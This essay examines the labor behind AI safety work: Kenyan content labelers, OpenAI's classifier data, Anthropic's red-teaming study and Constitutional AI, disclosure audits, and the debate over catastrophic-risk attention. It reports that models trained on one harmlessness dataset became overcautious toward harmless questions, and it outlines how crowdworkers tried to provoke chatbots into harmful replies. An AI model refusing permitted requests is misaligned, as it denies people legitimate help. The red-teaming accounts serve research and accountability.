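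Joan Kinyua, the president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, objects to the idea that data work is a first step to something better. In an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she argues that technology companies describe the work as entry-level or temporary and assume that this justifies exploiting workers, often with the support of politicians who want foreign investment. The evidence on whether the work leads to better jobs is mixed. Atkin and colleagues found higher incomes even among people who had since left Sama, although those who left may have been the ones with better offers. Muldoon and colleagues heard from managers that the company had recently had little success in placing employees in better jobs, and that they often stayed for more than five years, well beyond the target of three to four. It makes little sense to pay people with that much experience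 as beginners.

#### What the labelers knew when they agreed

Zwolinski's argument from choice assumes that workers know roughly what they are choosing. This was doubtful when the OpenAI project began, but by February 2022 the labelers had been reading the passages for months and knew what the job was like. When managers announced that it was ending, at least some of them objected. A defender of the argument can take this as better evidence of informed choice than their original decision to join. But some of the harm had already happened by then, and a person with a family to feed and no prospect of other work may want to keep a job that is making them ill.

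## What the laboratories' own papers say about exposing workers

When Perrigo asked OpenAI about the Kenyan labelers, a spokesperson replied that classifying and filtering harmful text and images was "a necessary step" in reducing the violent and sexual content in training data and in building tools to detect it. This claim is partly technical. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI had published evidence on it five months earlier, in a paper describing how they built the company's toxicity classifier.

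### Whether OpenAI needed people to read the text

Markov and colleagues trained versions of the classifier on three sets of data and tested them on passages from OpenAI's real traffic. The first set had about 90,000 public examples from academic datasets and web pages. The second added 69,000 synthetic examples. The third also included 60,000 labeled passages from real traffic.

The scores below run from 0 to 1. They combine precision, the share of flagged passages that are undesired, with recall, the share of undesired passages that the classifier flags. Each figure is the better result from two training methods.

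| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic examples | Plus labeled real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.730 | 0.745 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.936 |
| Hate | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.281 | 0.296 | 0.632 |
| Violence | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.453 | 0.507 | 0.533 |

In most categories the labeled traffic made by far the largest difference. The team also tried adding passages that needed no labelers. GPT-3 wrote twice as many of these as the labeled training set contained, and the team assumed that a passage was undesired whenever GPT-3 had been instructed to write something undesired. Adding these passages made the classifier worse. So in 2022 OpenAI had good technical reasons to want people to read and label real text.

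The experiment doesn't show how much workers needed to read, because it tested only two amounts, 60,000 labeled passages and none. In a separate test, three rounds of about 2,000 well-chosen passages each were enough to improve the classifier significantly in every category. For extremely graphic violence, presumably some of the worst material to read, the 60,000 labels raised the score only from 0.507 to 0.533. The test set had about 5,500 passages, so the results for rare categories may depend on a handful of examples. People had also labeled the web pages in the first set, so even the weakest version of the classifier relied on some human reading.

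OpenAI used the same phrase, "a necessary step", about labeling harmful images. But it told Perrigo that its filters did not need images of child sexual abuse as input, though Sama had collected some.

Markov and colleagues give a further justification in their acknowledgments, where they thank the data workers for helping to make content moderation "less demanding of human labor". A labeler's decision can spare both moderators and users from reading similar passages later. If that works, some of the harm moves from one group of badly paid workers to another, smaller group. Critics who describe harm moving from users to workers tend to leave this out.

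### Who did the work, and on what terms

OpenAI's classifier paper has a short passage on the welfare of its annotators, who came from unnamed vendors. Counselors vetted the annotators and explained the risks before they opted in. They had access to mental health support and could opt out at any time. The main text does not give their pay or country.

This arrangement is much better than the one the labelers at Sama described. The two accounts may concern different people, since OpenAI does not disclose its vendors and may have used several. But the paper came out in August 2022, five months after Sama delivered its last batch, and OpenAI later told Perrigo that it had believed much the same about Sama. The passage probably describes what the vendors had promised, and nothing in it indicates that anyone from OpenAI checked.

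Ouyang and colleagues did at least name the companies through which OpenAI found InstructGPT's labelers. Anthropic published the fullest account of that period, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It describes 38,961 attempts to make a chatbot misbehave, collected between November 2021 and June 2022. The Sama project also began in November 2021.

The 324 red teamers all lived in the United States. Each wrote a short plan of attack and then talked to the chatbot, usually for one to four turns. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers used the workers' picks to train a reward model to recognize harmful replies.

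| | OpenAI's annotators | Anthropic's red teamers | Anthropic's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Label passages for a classifier | Provoke harmful replies | Read and rate finished attacks |
| Recruited through | Unnamed vendors | Amazon Mechanical Turk (307), Upwork (17) | Upwork |
| Pay | Not given | $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $20 an hour on Upwork | At least $20 an hour |
| Choice of material | Could opt out | Chose their own topics | Could preview a conversation and skip it |
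| Support | Counselors, wellness resources | Warnings, advice on breaks | Warnings, group chat with the researchers |

Workers could finish at least two sets of five conversations an hour, so the piece rate came to at least $15 an hour, which was California's minimum wage at the time. Average pay on Mechanical Turk was around $3 an hour.

The work was also lighter than at Sama. About 50 people carried out some 80 percent of the attacks, or roughly 620 conversations each. At two sets of five conversations an hour, that is at most 62 hours each over eight months, less than a Sama labeler worked in two weeks.

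Ganguli and colleagues chose these safeguards after interviewing people who had managed content moderation at large technology companies. The managers' advice included paying workers for their time instead of setting quotas, because quotas add to the stress of the material. Anthropic could follow this advice only for the reviewers. The red teamers on Mechanical Turk earned more by working faster, and some of them repeatedly submitted the same request for an insult with one word changed.

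So at least one laboratory knew about these protections, and could afford them, while Sama's staff were labeling for OpenAI. Not all of the protections would have worked at Sama. A red teamer who can't stand the subject of child abuse can attack the chatbot on another subject, but somebody has to read about child abuse to train a classifier for it. Clear warnings and hourly pay without quotas would have worked in both jobs.

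#### How the reviewers felt

Anthropic also asked workers about their feelings. The only figures Ganguli and colleagues give come from the reviewers who read finished attacks, but later writers have cited the results as evidence about red teamers. The survey received 49 responses from a pool of 15 reviewers. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), the average was 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 1.73 for attentive. One reviewer wrote that the tasks were "so fun". About the red teamers, the paper reports only that they enjoyed the work, according to surveys and informal feedback.

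The survey was optional, and the researchers sent it out manually in the same chat channel they used to assign work, so an unhappy reviewer had reasons to keep quiet. It asked about feelings after tasks just completed, not about sleep or intrusive memories months later. The average of 0.31 for upset could also have come from 45 responses of 0 and four close to 4. The results make it unlikely that most reviewers were miserable, but some may have been.

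#### What the labels were worth

An outside audit gives a better idea of what Anthropic's workers read. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined the dataset that Anthropic collected for its 2022 paper on helpful and harmless training and then released publicly. The harmless part has about 42,000 conversations, each with a reply that a worker chose as less harmful. The auditors read a tenth of these conversations.

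- In 43.7 percent, even the preferred reply was harmful. The worker had read two harmful replies and chosen the milder one.
- In 44.5 percent, the preferred reply was harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
- In 11.8 percent, the model had refused or explained why the request was harmful.

Anthropic deliberately left workers to decide what counted as harmful. Some tried to provoke the model with questions about alphabet soup, and others with requests about bestiality and violent crime. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained small models on the data, the models became too cautious about harmless questions, and more so for some demographic groups than for others.

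This suggests that the workers' reading improved safety less than the number of labels implies. The labels still have some use, because a choice between a terrible reply and a bad one shows which is worse. But with clearer instructions, each disturbing reply that a worker read would probably have contributed more to safety.

### What other research papers disclose

Anthropic's account of its red teamers was unusually detailed for AI research. In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) checked how often researchers report on the people they pay for data. They searched the papers accepted at two leading conferences, NeurIPS from 2018 to 2021 and ICLR from 2018 to 2022, for words such as "annotator" and "Mechanical Turk". They read the matches and kept those whose authors had collected new data from crowdworkers. Of the 10,134 papers, 271 qualified, 143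 from NeurIPS and 128 from ICLR.

For each paper they recorded whether the authors mentioned an ethics review, payment, the workers' consent or the workers' demographics. These are the counts for NeurIPS:

| Year | Papers | Ethics review | Payment | Consent | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 37 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2020 | 34 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2021 | 48 | 9 | 26 | 8 | 5 |
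| Total | 143 | 15 | 35 | 12 | 13 |

A checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2021 probably caused that year's jump in payment disclosures. It included a question about the hourly wage, and the share of authors who gave payment details rose from 12 to 54 percent. It also included a question about ethics review, but the share who reported one rose only from 18 to 19 percent. One explanation is that any author can look up a wage but can report a review only if one took place.

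ICLR asked for less disclosure, and none of its 41 qualifying papers from 2018 and 2019 disclosed anything in the four categories. Over the whole period, 5 percent reported some form of ethics oversight, according to Hawkins's own 2023 summary of *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*. Papers in psychology and human-computer interaction reported it much more often.

Some of this gap comes from United States law, which requires ethics boards to review only federally funded research that studies people. A psychologist who pays crowdworkers to take a memory test is studying them, but an engineer who pays the same workers to label insults is studying a model, even if the insults are worse for the workers than the test. Anthropic's red teaming also fell outside this requirement, and Ganguli and colleagues describe their ethics review as informal and internal.

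The audit measures only what researchers wrote, and a researcher may pay well without mentioning it. Most of the tasks probably involved nothing disturbing, and the data end before ChatGPT came out. Hawkins was working on operational ethics and safety at Google DeepMind when he published the summary, so he had both inside knowledge of the industry and a stake in it. Still, outsiders can't tell from most of these papers whether labelers had fair terms. The NeurIPS result suggests a simple remedy, since a single question on a form more than quadrupled the share of authors who disclosed pay.

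### How AI feedback replaced some of the labelers

In December 2022, a month before the TIME investigation, Anthropic published a method that removed people from one of the most unpleasant parts of RLHF, comparing harmful replies. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used AI feedback to train a chatbot to be harmless, based on written principles they called a constitution. They wrote 16 principles for each of two stages, and admit that they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way.

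#### First stage: the model corrects itself

1. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it a request meant to provoke a harmful answer. In one example a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. They instructed the model to criticize its own answer according to a principle picked at random. It wrote that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
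3. They told the model to rewrite the answer to remove the problem. The new version advised against the idea.
4. They repeated the criticism and rewriting, for four rounds in all, with a newly picked principle each time. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm.
5. They trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

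#### Second stage: a model compares answers

The model from the first stage wrote two answers, A and B, to each harmful request. A separate feedback model then received the request, both answers and one principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give. It had to complete the sentence "The answer is" with A or B.

The researchers did not just record the winner. They looked at the probability that the feedback model gave to each letter and turned the two into a target. If it gave A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.20, the calculation would be:

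target for A = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75

The researchers then trained a reward model on these targets, as they would on workers' choices. In ordinary RLHF, a worker who picks A gives a target of 1, however close the decision was. A target of 0.75 also records how uncertain the feedback model was, and the researchers found that such targets worked much better than targets of 0 or 1. In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering. Its probabilities were then almost always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited the targets to between 0.40 and 0.60 to keep the chatbot's responses from becoming extreme. The last step was the same as in RLHF.

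Crowdworkers who compared the finished models judged those trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels. The new models also almost never dodged a question, whereas the older ones often gave a stock refusal. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels, because the researchers told crowdworkers in the tests to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. The people who had labeled the older data had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasion as a result. The experiment shows that AI feedback could replace the human labels, but not that it is better than labels from people with equally good instructions.

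#### The human work that remained

Anthropic did not use a single human label for harmlessness in training these models, but it still relied on people at several points.

- **Harmful requests.** People had written 42,496 of them, largely in the red teaming that Ganguli and colleagues describe. A model wrote another 140,335 for the first stage, and 491,142 more for the final training. The human share was therefore 23 percent at first and about 6 percent by the end.
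- **Helpfulness.** Workers supplied 135,296 comparisons of which answer was more useful. Little of this is likely to have been disturbing.
- **Testing.** Workers from the labeling company Surge AI made more than 18,000 comparisons between the finished models, and some of this work again involved drawing out harmful answers.

AI feedback supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. People making them would have had to read over 365,000 replies, many of them harmful. Anthropic probably would not have paid for that many, so a fairer benchmark is the roughly 42,000 comparisons in its earlier human dataset. People had already done that work, so the method spared workers only the later rounds. A developer who wants to change the rules can now edit a principle and have the model relabel everything, instead of asking people to do it.

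Bai and colleagues list four motives at the start: to supervise AI systems with less human effort, to stop evasive answers, to make the rules visible, and to save time when the rules change. Relief for workers is not among them, but near the end they mention as a benefit that Anthropic may no longer need "an army of human red teamers" for such unsavory work. In the same passage they warn that less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not properly observed.

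In 2023 both companies gave more prominence to the benefit of sparing people from disturbing material. Anthropic wrote in its May explanation of Claude's constitution that one drawback of human feedback is that people may have to deal with disturbing outputs. In an August post about using GPT-4 for content moderation, OpenAI suggested that the model could relieve the mental burden on human moderators. Both appeared after the TIME investigation, but Anthropic's researchers had made the point before it, so the concern was not just a response to bad publicity.

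### What people still have to read

In 2022, the feedback model in Anthropic's experiments had 52 billion parameters and was only approaching the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. Current models are far more capable, so the failure of GPT-3's automatic labels is a poor guide to what they can do. Developers with clear written rules now have much less reason to have people read tens of thousands of abusive passages, as workers at Sama did.

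People still have to check the labels, though this can take much less reading. When Markov and colleagues audited their annotators, they drew 20 passages from each of eight categories, or 160 passages. Workers at Sama said they read about that many in one shift. A company that used a model for most of the labeling and people for the audits could greatly reduce workers' exposure. But no laboratory seems to have published how many disturbing passages its workers read in a year, so outsiders can't tell how far the total has fallen, or whether growing demand for data has offset the reduction.

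The remaining work may also be harder. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) observe in *Locating Risk* that as routine labeling becomes automated, workers increasingly get the complex and sensitive tasks. Suppose 100 passages in a batch of 1,000 are disturbing, and a model can confidently label 900 passages, including 60 of the disturbing ones. People then read 40 disturbing passages instead of 100, but those 40 make up 40 percent of their reading, up from 10 percent, and they are the ambiguous ones that take the most thought. An employer who kept the old daily quota would reduce the total harm but make each worker's day worse.

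#### Red teaming

Developers no longer depend on a crowd of general workers for red teaming. *When Testing AI Tests Us* lists in-house security teams, networks of outside experts and rewards for members of the public who find faults. Researchers are also automating the work. Anthropic, for example, had a model write most of its harmful requests. The paper argues that red teaming still depends largely on people, because harms vary with context and testers draw on their own experience to anticipate them. This argument is more convincing for new kinds of harm than for familiar ones, because a model can easily produce many variations on a racist request, but a person has to think of abuse that nobody has tried yet.

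It is unclear whether provoking harmful text is worse for a person than reading it. Ganguli and colleagues treated reading as the riskier job because reviewers saw conversations they had not written, and gave the reviewers more protection. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues instead that taking an active part adds a separate harm. A red teamer may have to think and write like a white supremacist for hours, and can feel guilt or shame afterward that a reader would not.

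The paper supports this with research on other activities. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. Killing in war is very different from typing insults to a chatbot, and a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is a closer comparison. Participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real, and still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker, but still present, when the character communicated only by text. So pretending to do harm can be stressful, though stress during an experiment is much milder than lasting injury. The paper also cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which red teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. Nobody seems to have compared red teamers with reviewers who dealt with the same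 material, so the question remains unsettled.

Previews, skipping and time limits should help if the problem is reading, but a red teamer might benefit more from actors' ways of leaving a role behind if the problem is playing the part. The paper draws on the habits of actors, therapists and war photographers for this purpose. It also notes that OpenAI's guidance on outside red teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

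#### Whether workers get a warning

Informed consent depends on what a worker learns before accepting the task. Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people in universities and companies who design tasks with sensitive content and post them on open crowdsourcing platforms. They found no shared standard. Designers relied on their own sense of what would upset someone, worded warnings in very different ways, and often learned only afterward, from indirect signs, that a task had hurt people.

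Many of the designers also believed that warnings could damage their data. They could believe this without being callous, because if a warning drives away the people whom a slur would hurt most, the remaining labelers may be worse at recognizing it. But whoever decides how much to tell workers then has a conflict of interest. The designers often had little outside help in resolving it, because much of this work takes place inside companies, where no ethics board reviews it.

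Interviews with 23 people, recruited partly through LinkedIn and referrals, can't show how often workers go without a warning. People who agree to discuss the subject are probably more careful than average, so practice elsewhere may well be worse. The study also covers open platforms, not outsourcing firms like Sama, where a manager stands between the client and the worker.

Platforms differ in how they handle warnings about disturbing content. Prolific, which many researchers use, asks task designers during setup whether a task contains explicit or disturbing material. Amazon Mechanical Turk mentions such content in its terms of use but gives designers fewer tools for disclosing it. Two people who label the same messages from a suicide hotline may therefore get very different warnings, depending on which platform they use.

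## Whether attention to catastrophic risk draws attention from labor

If the distraction argument holds for labor, data workers get less public concern, money or legal protection than they would if fewer people worried about AI catastrophe. Nobody seems to have measured this for data workers, but several researchers have studied it for present harms in general, using survey experiments, search and grant records, and counts of research papers.

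### What reading about extinction does to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone.

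Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

The headlines about extinction raised people's worry about it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

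| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

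A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

Six of the seven changes are increases, mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Only the drop of 0.42 fits the distraction argument, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. The June study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40. A large distraction effect looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

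Ratings can also miss trade-offs, because someone can give every harm a 10, while a foundation can't spend the same dollar on two problems. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings as well, but they based their main test on separate ratings. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

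Hoes and Gilardi name bias, misinformation, job losses and ethical issues as immediate harms, but not the exploitation of data workers. Job losses come closest, though a person can worry about losing work to a chatbot without having heard of the people who labeled its training data. Attention to catastrophic risk could hardly reduce concern for these workers among people who had none to begin with.

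Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the message is about nearby harms, such as disrupted employment or damage to mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization.

This evidence doesn't show how institutions behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that it leaves open who gets funding, whose expertise counts and what regulators look at. A minister may prioritize catastrophic risk even if voters still worry about their jobs.

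### Searches, grants and policy in 2023

In late 2023, someone who worked in AI governance examined real events to see whether attention to catastrophic risk had distracted from other concerns, and posted the results on the main forum for effective altruists. The author disclosed that they were closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp. Interest in AI catastrophe had jumped that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers signed public warnings, so the author compared events before and after the jump.

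Using Google search data from January 2022 onward, the author estimated how searches for each of 14 topics, including people and organizations in the ethics camp, changed with interest in existential risk, controlling for general interest in AI. For ten topics, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in existential risk. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Several of the ethics camp's best-known advocates also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge.

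The author called the search evidence weak, because the estimates assume that no other event affected both kinds of interest. The searches also don't show whether interest in data labor changed, because none of the 14 search topics was about it. Reporters who covered the extinction warnings also interviewed people who rejected them, so a critic could become better known for disputing extinction without anyone learning more about data workers.

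The grant records are more relevant, because Gebru's institute, DAIR, works on labor. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. But the MacArthur Foundation had also given DAIR $1 million over two years in 2021, and the author's table lists no later MacArthur grant, so DAIR's total income from the two foundations may not have grown. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timeline.

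The author noted that President Biden's October 2023 executive order covered bias, privacy and job displacement. Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects related to catastrophe.

This evidence covers only about half a year after the surge. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 grants may reflect decisions made before it. Still, the analysis makes it hard to believe the worst version of the argument, in which funders and lawmakers quickly abandon work on present harms.

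The author ended by dismissing the whole dispute, arguing that people who agreed about the size of the risks would soon agree about where attention should go. This is partly right, but a company's duties to its labelers don't depend on how likely extinction is.

### Labor's share of a growing field

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) studied how AI ethics and AI safety research treat harm to Black people. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. They argue that safety has overshadowed ethics and shifted political attention away from present harms.

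By their count, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all papers. Ethics also grew, from 318 papers to 1,213, or from 4.6 to 6.0 percent. At the general conferences on machine learning and language, however, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025. Ethics might also have grown faster without competition from safety, and counts of published papers cannot rule that out.

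Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 58 (1.4 percent) were mainly about labor and data work. Papers on privacy outnumbered them 16 to 1. No safety paper could be classified under labor, because Silva and Oduro based their list of safety topics on the field's own research agendas, and the list has no labor category. It does include red teaming and alignment training, which together account for 820 papers and both often depend on data workers.

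Safety research can't be the main reason labor makes up a small share of ethics research. In October 2022, when safety papers were still rare and interest in catastrophic risk had not yet surged, Williams and colleagues were already complaining that fellow ethics researchers neglected workers. Ethics researchers mostly chose to study fairness and privacy. Still, labor might have received more attention after the TIME investigation if the extinction warnings had not followed within months. Testing that would require tracking research, news coverage and funding related to data workers through 2023, but Silva and Oduro give no yearly figures for labor. Their conference sample also omits the journals where many sociologists of work publish.

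### How separate the two fields are

Studies of collaboration are often cited in this dispute, but they do not measure whether attention to catastrophic risk draws attention from labor. Two fields can both grow with no collaboration between them, and researchers can compete for the same grant even if they work closely together.

Roytburg and Miller searched for papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove those that were mainly about something else. They scored each remaining paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, and papers with only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics. The other 609, or 9.5 percent, were mixed. "Human feedback" was on the safety list and "labor rights" was on the ethics list, so a paper on the labor rights of people who give human feedback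 would count as a link between the fields even if no safety researcher read it.

Their finding that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within a group needs some unpacking. They also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' collaborations are with other safety authors, and that the figure for ethics authors is 68.2 percent. Suppose there are 100 links between the two groups. The percentages then imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

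(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 491 ÷ 591 ≈ 83.1 percent

The figures match only if every link joins two people from the pure groups. The calculation must therefore either leave out mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the 4,564 people in the network, or assign them to one side. If authors in this example chose partners without regard to field, about 51 percent of links would stay within a group, so the separation is real, but it describes the more specialized half of the researchers.

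Other results in the paper make the divide look milder. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent are connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were random. But only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors are connected that closely, so ethics researchers are slightly farther from each other than from safety researchers.

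The safety group is also broader than its name suggests. Silva and Oduro checked Roytburg and Miller's labels on papers that both teams had collected. They agreed with the labels on 81 percent of the ethics papers but only 27 percent of the 1,882 safety papers, because Roytburg and Miller had included general work on making models robust and reliable in the safety group. Much of the measured gap is therefore between ethics researchers and engineers who may never have considered catastrophic risk.

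Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with each other's ideas. In their collection, 75 percent of ethics papers never mention safety and 60 percent of safety papers never mention ethics. Only 1.5 percent of ethics papers reject the other field's approach outright, about four times the share of safety papers that do.

Papers that engage closely with the other field often discuss human values. Moral reasoning and reward modeling each came up in about 25 to 38 percent of the papers that seriously argued with the other field or tried to build on it, compared with about 10 percent of papers that ignored it. Reward modeling relies on labelers' choices, so the main point of contact between the fields is a method that depends on data workers. The debate over this method is about whose values a model should learn. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five subjects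 for joint work, including the validity of tests and the security of open models, but not the labelers' conditions.

### Proposals to unite the camps

Some authors reject the choice between present and future harms. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in the journal *Science* in July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argue that the technical agenda for AI safety is too narrow. They say that only a "sociotechnical approach", which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, can limit both current and potential dangers.

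In their opening, which the Social Science Research Council reposted, they note that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current systems. The distraction argument predicts this sort of trade-off. The cuts would also matter to moderators, who apply the content rules that these teams oversee. But the timing alone can't show that safety research caused the cuts, which companies might have made anyway to save money.

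The abstract does not mention data workers. They would fit easily into a sociotechnical approach, because outsourcing firms and labelers are part of the system that produces a model. They fit less easily into the definition in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), under which people would judge every effort to prevent harm from AI systems on its merits, whether it concerns bias or catastrophe. A labeler who develops nightmares has been hurt by building an AI system, before anyone uses it, so the definition could be read to include or exclude that harm.

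Roytburg and Miller want tests that require a model to resist manipulation and treat groups fairly at the same time, and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also recommend participatory design, in which the people a system affects help shape it. Their examples don't include data workers, but a laboratory could use the same method to let labelers help set quotas and exposure limits.

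Another way to connect the camps is to argue that present harms make catastrophe more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) does for the social and political effects of existing AI. A similar case for labor could start from the doubts that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues raised about labels from precarious workers. If those labels are poor, the developer may learn less about whether a model is safe. Safety researchers would then have their own reason to care about working conditions, but that reason would rest on the usefulness of the workers' welfare and would disappear if AI feedback replaced the workers.

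Some people don't want AI ethics and AI safety to merge. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who calls it absurd to put the survival of civilization and the diversity of generated images under one term. Silva and Oduro worry about nearly the opposite, that safety might absorb research on race on safety's existing terms. Data workers could face the same problem if a combined field counted their injuries only when those injuries affected the model.

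*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) proposes placing AI safety within the broader tradition of technological safety. Labor is a more established concern in that tradition. A chemical plant's safety program, for example, has to protect both its workers and the neighboring town, and people don't regard protecting the workers as a distraction from protecting the town.

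## Data labor in frontier-risk letters, reports and laws

Frontier risk is the risk of severe or catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have written letters, reports and laws about it. These documents show which harms people in the safety camp and the officials who listen to them count as frontier risks.

AI affects workers in several ways, and a document can cover one without the others. Building AI can harm the data workers who label its training data and test it. People can lose their jobs when AI does the work instead. Employers can also use AI to screen applicants, track how fast people work or decide whom to fire, which researchers call algorithmic management.

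404 Media reported that Kenyan labelers look at disturbing material for hours and are managed mostly by opaque algorithms. They could also lose the work as developers train models on machine-written data. A law against unfair firing by algorithm might help some labelers even if it doesn't mention them, but it would not limit how many descriptions of child abuse a person reads in a shift.

### What the documents cover

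In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it had 27,565 signatures by early May. One of its four questions to readers was "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" It also called for legal liability for harm caused by AI, and for public institutions that could cope with economic disruption. It did not mention data workers, although the first work in its notes is the Stochastic Parrots paper, whose authors rejected the letter.

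The signatories wanted developers to focus on making existing systems safer, better aligned and more trustworthy. In 2023 that work relied heavily on human feedback and testing, so a pause might well have kept data workers as busy as before.

The extinction statement of May 2023 is a single 22-word sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the short statement aimed to overcome people's difficulty in voicing concern about the most severe risks. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organizers added that it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing. Their director named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, but not labor. The statement is too short for its omission of data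 workers to tell us much about what the signatories thought of them.

That November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organizations and individuals had criticized the event in an open letter to the British prime minister. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. The signatories complained of too much speculation about remote risks and pointed to harms people already suffered, such as "being fired from your job by algorithm".

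The governments at the summit also commissioned a regular scientific review, published as *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, the European Commission published the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, and California passed SB 53, a law on transparency about frontier AI.

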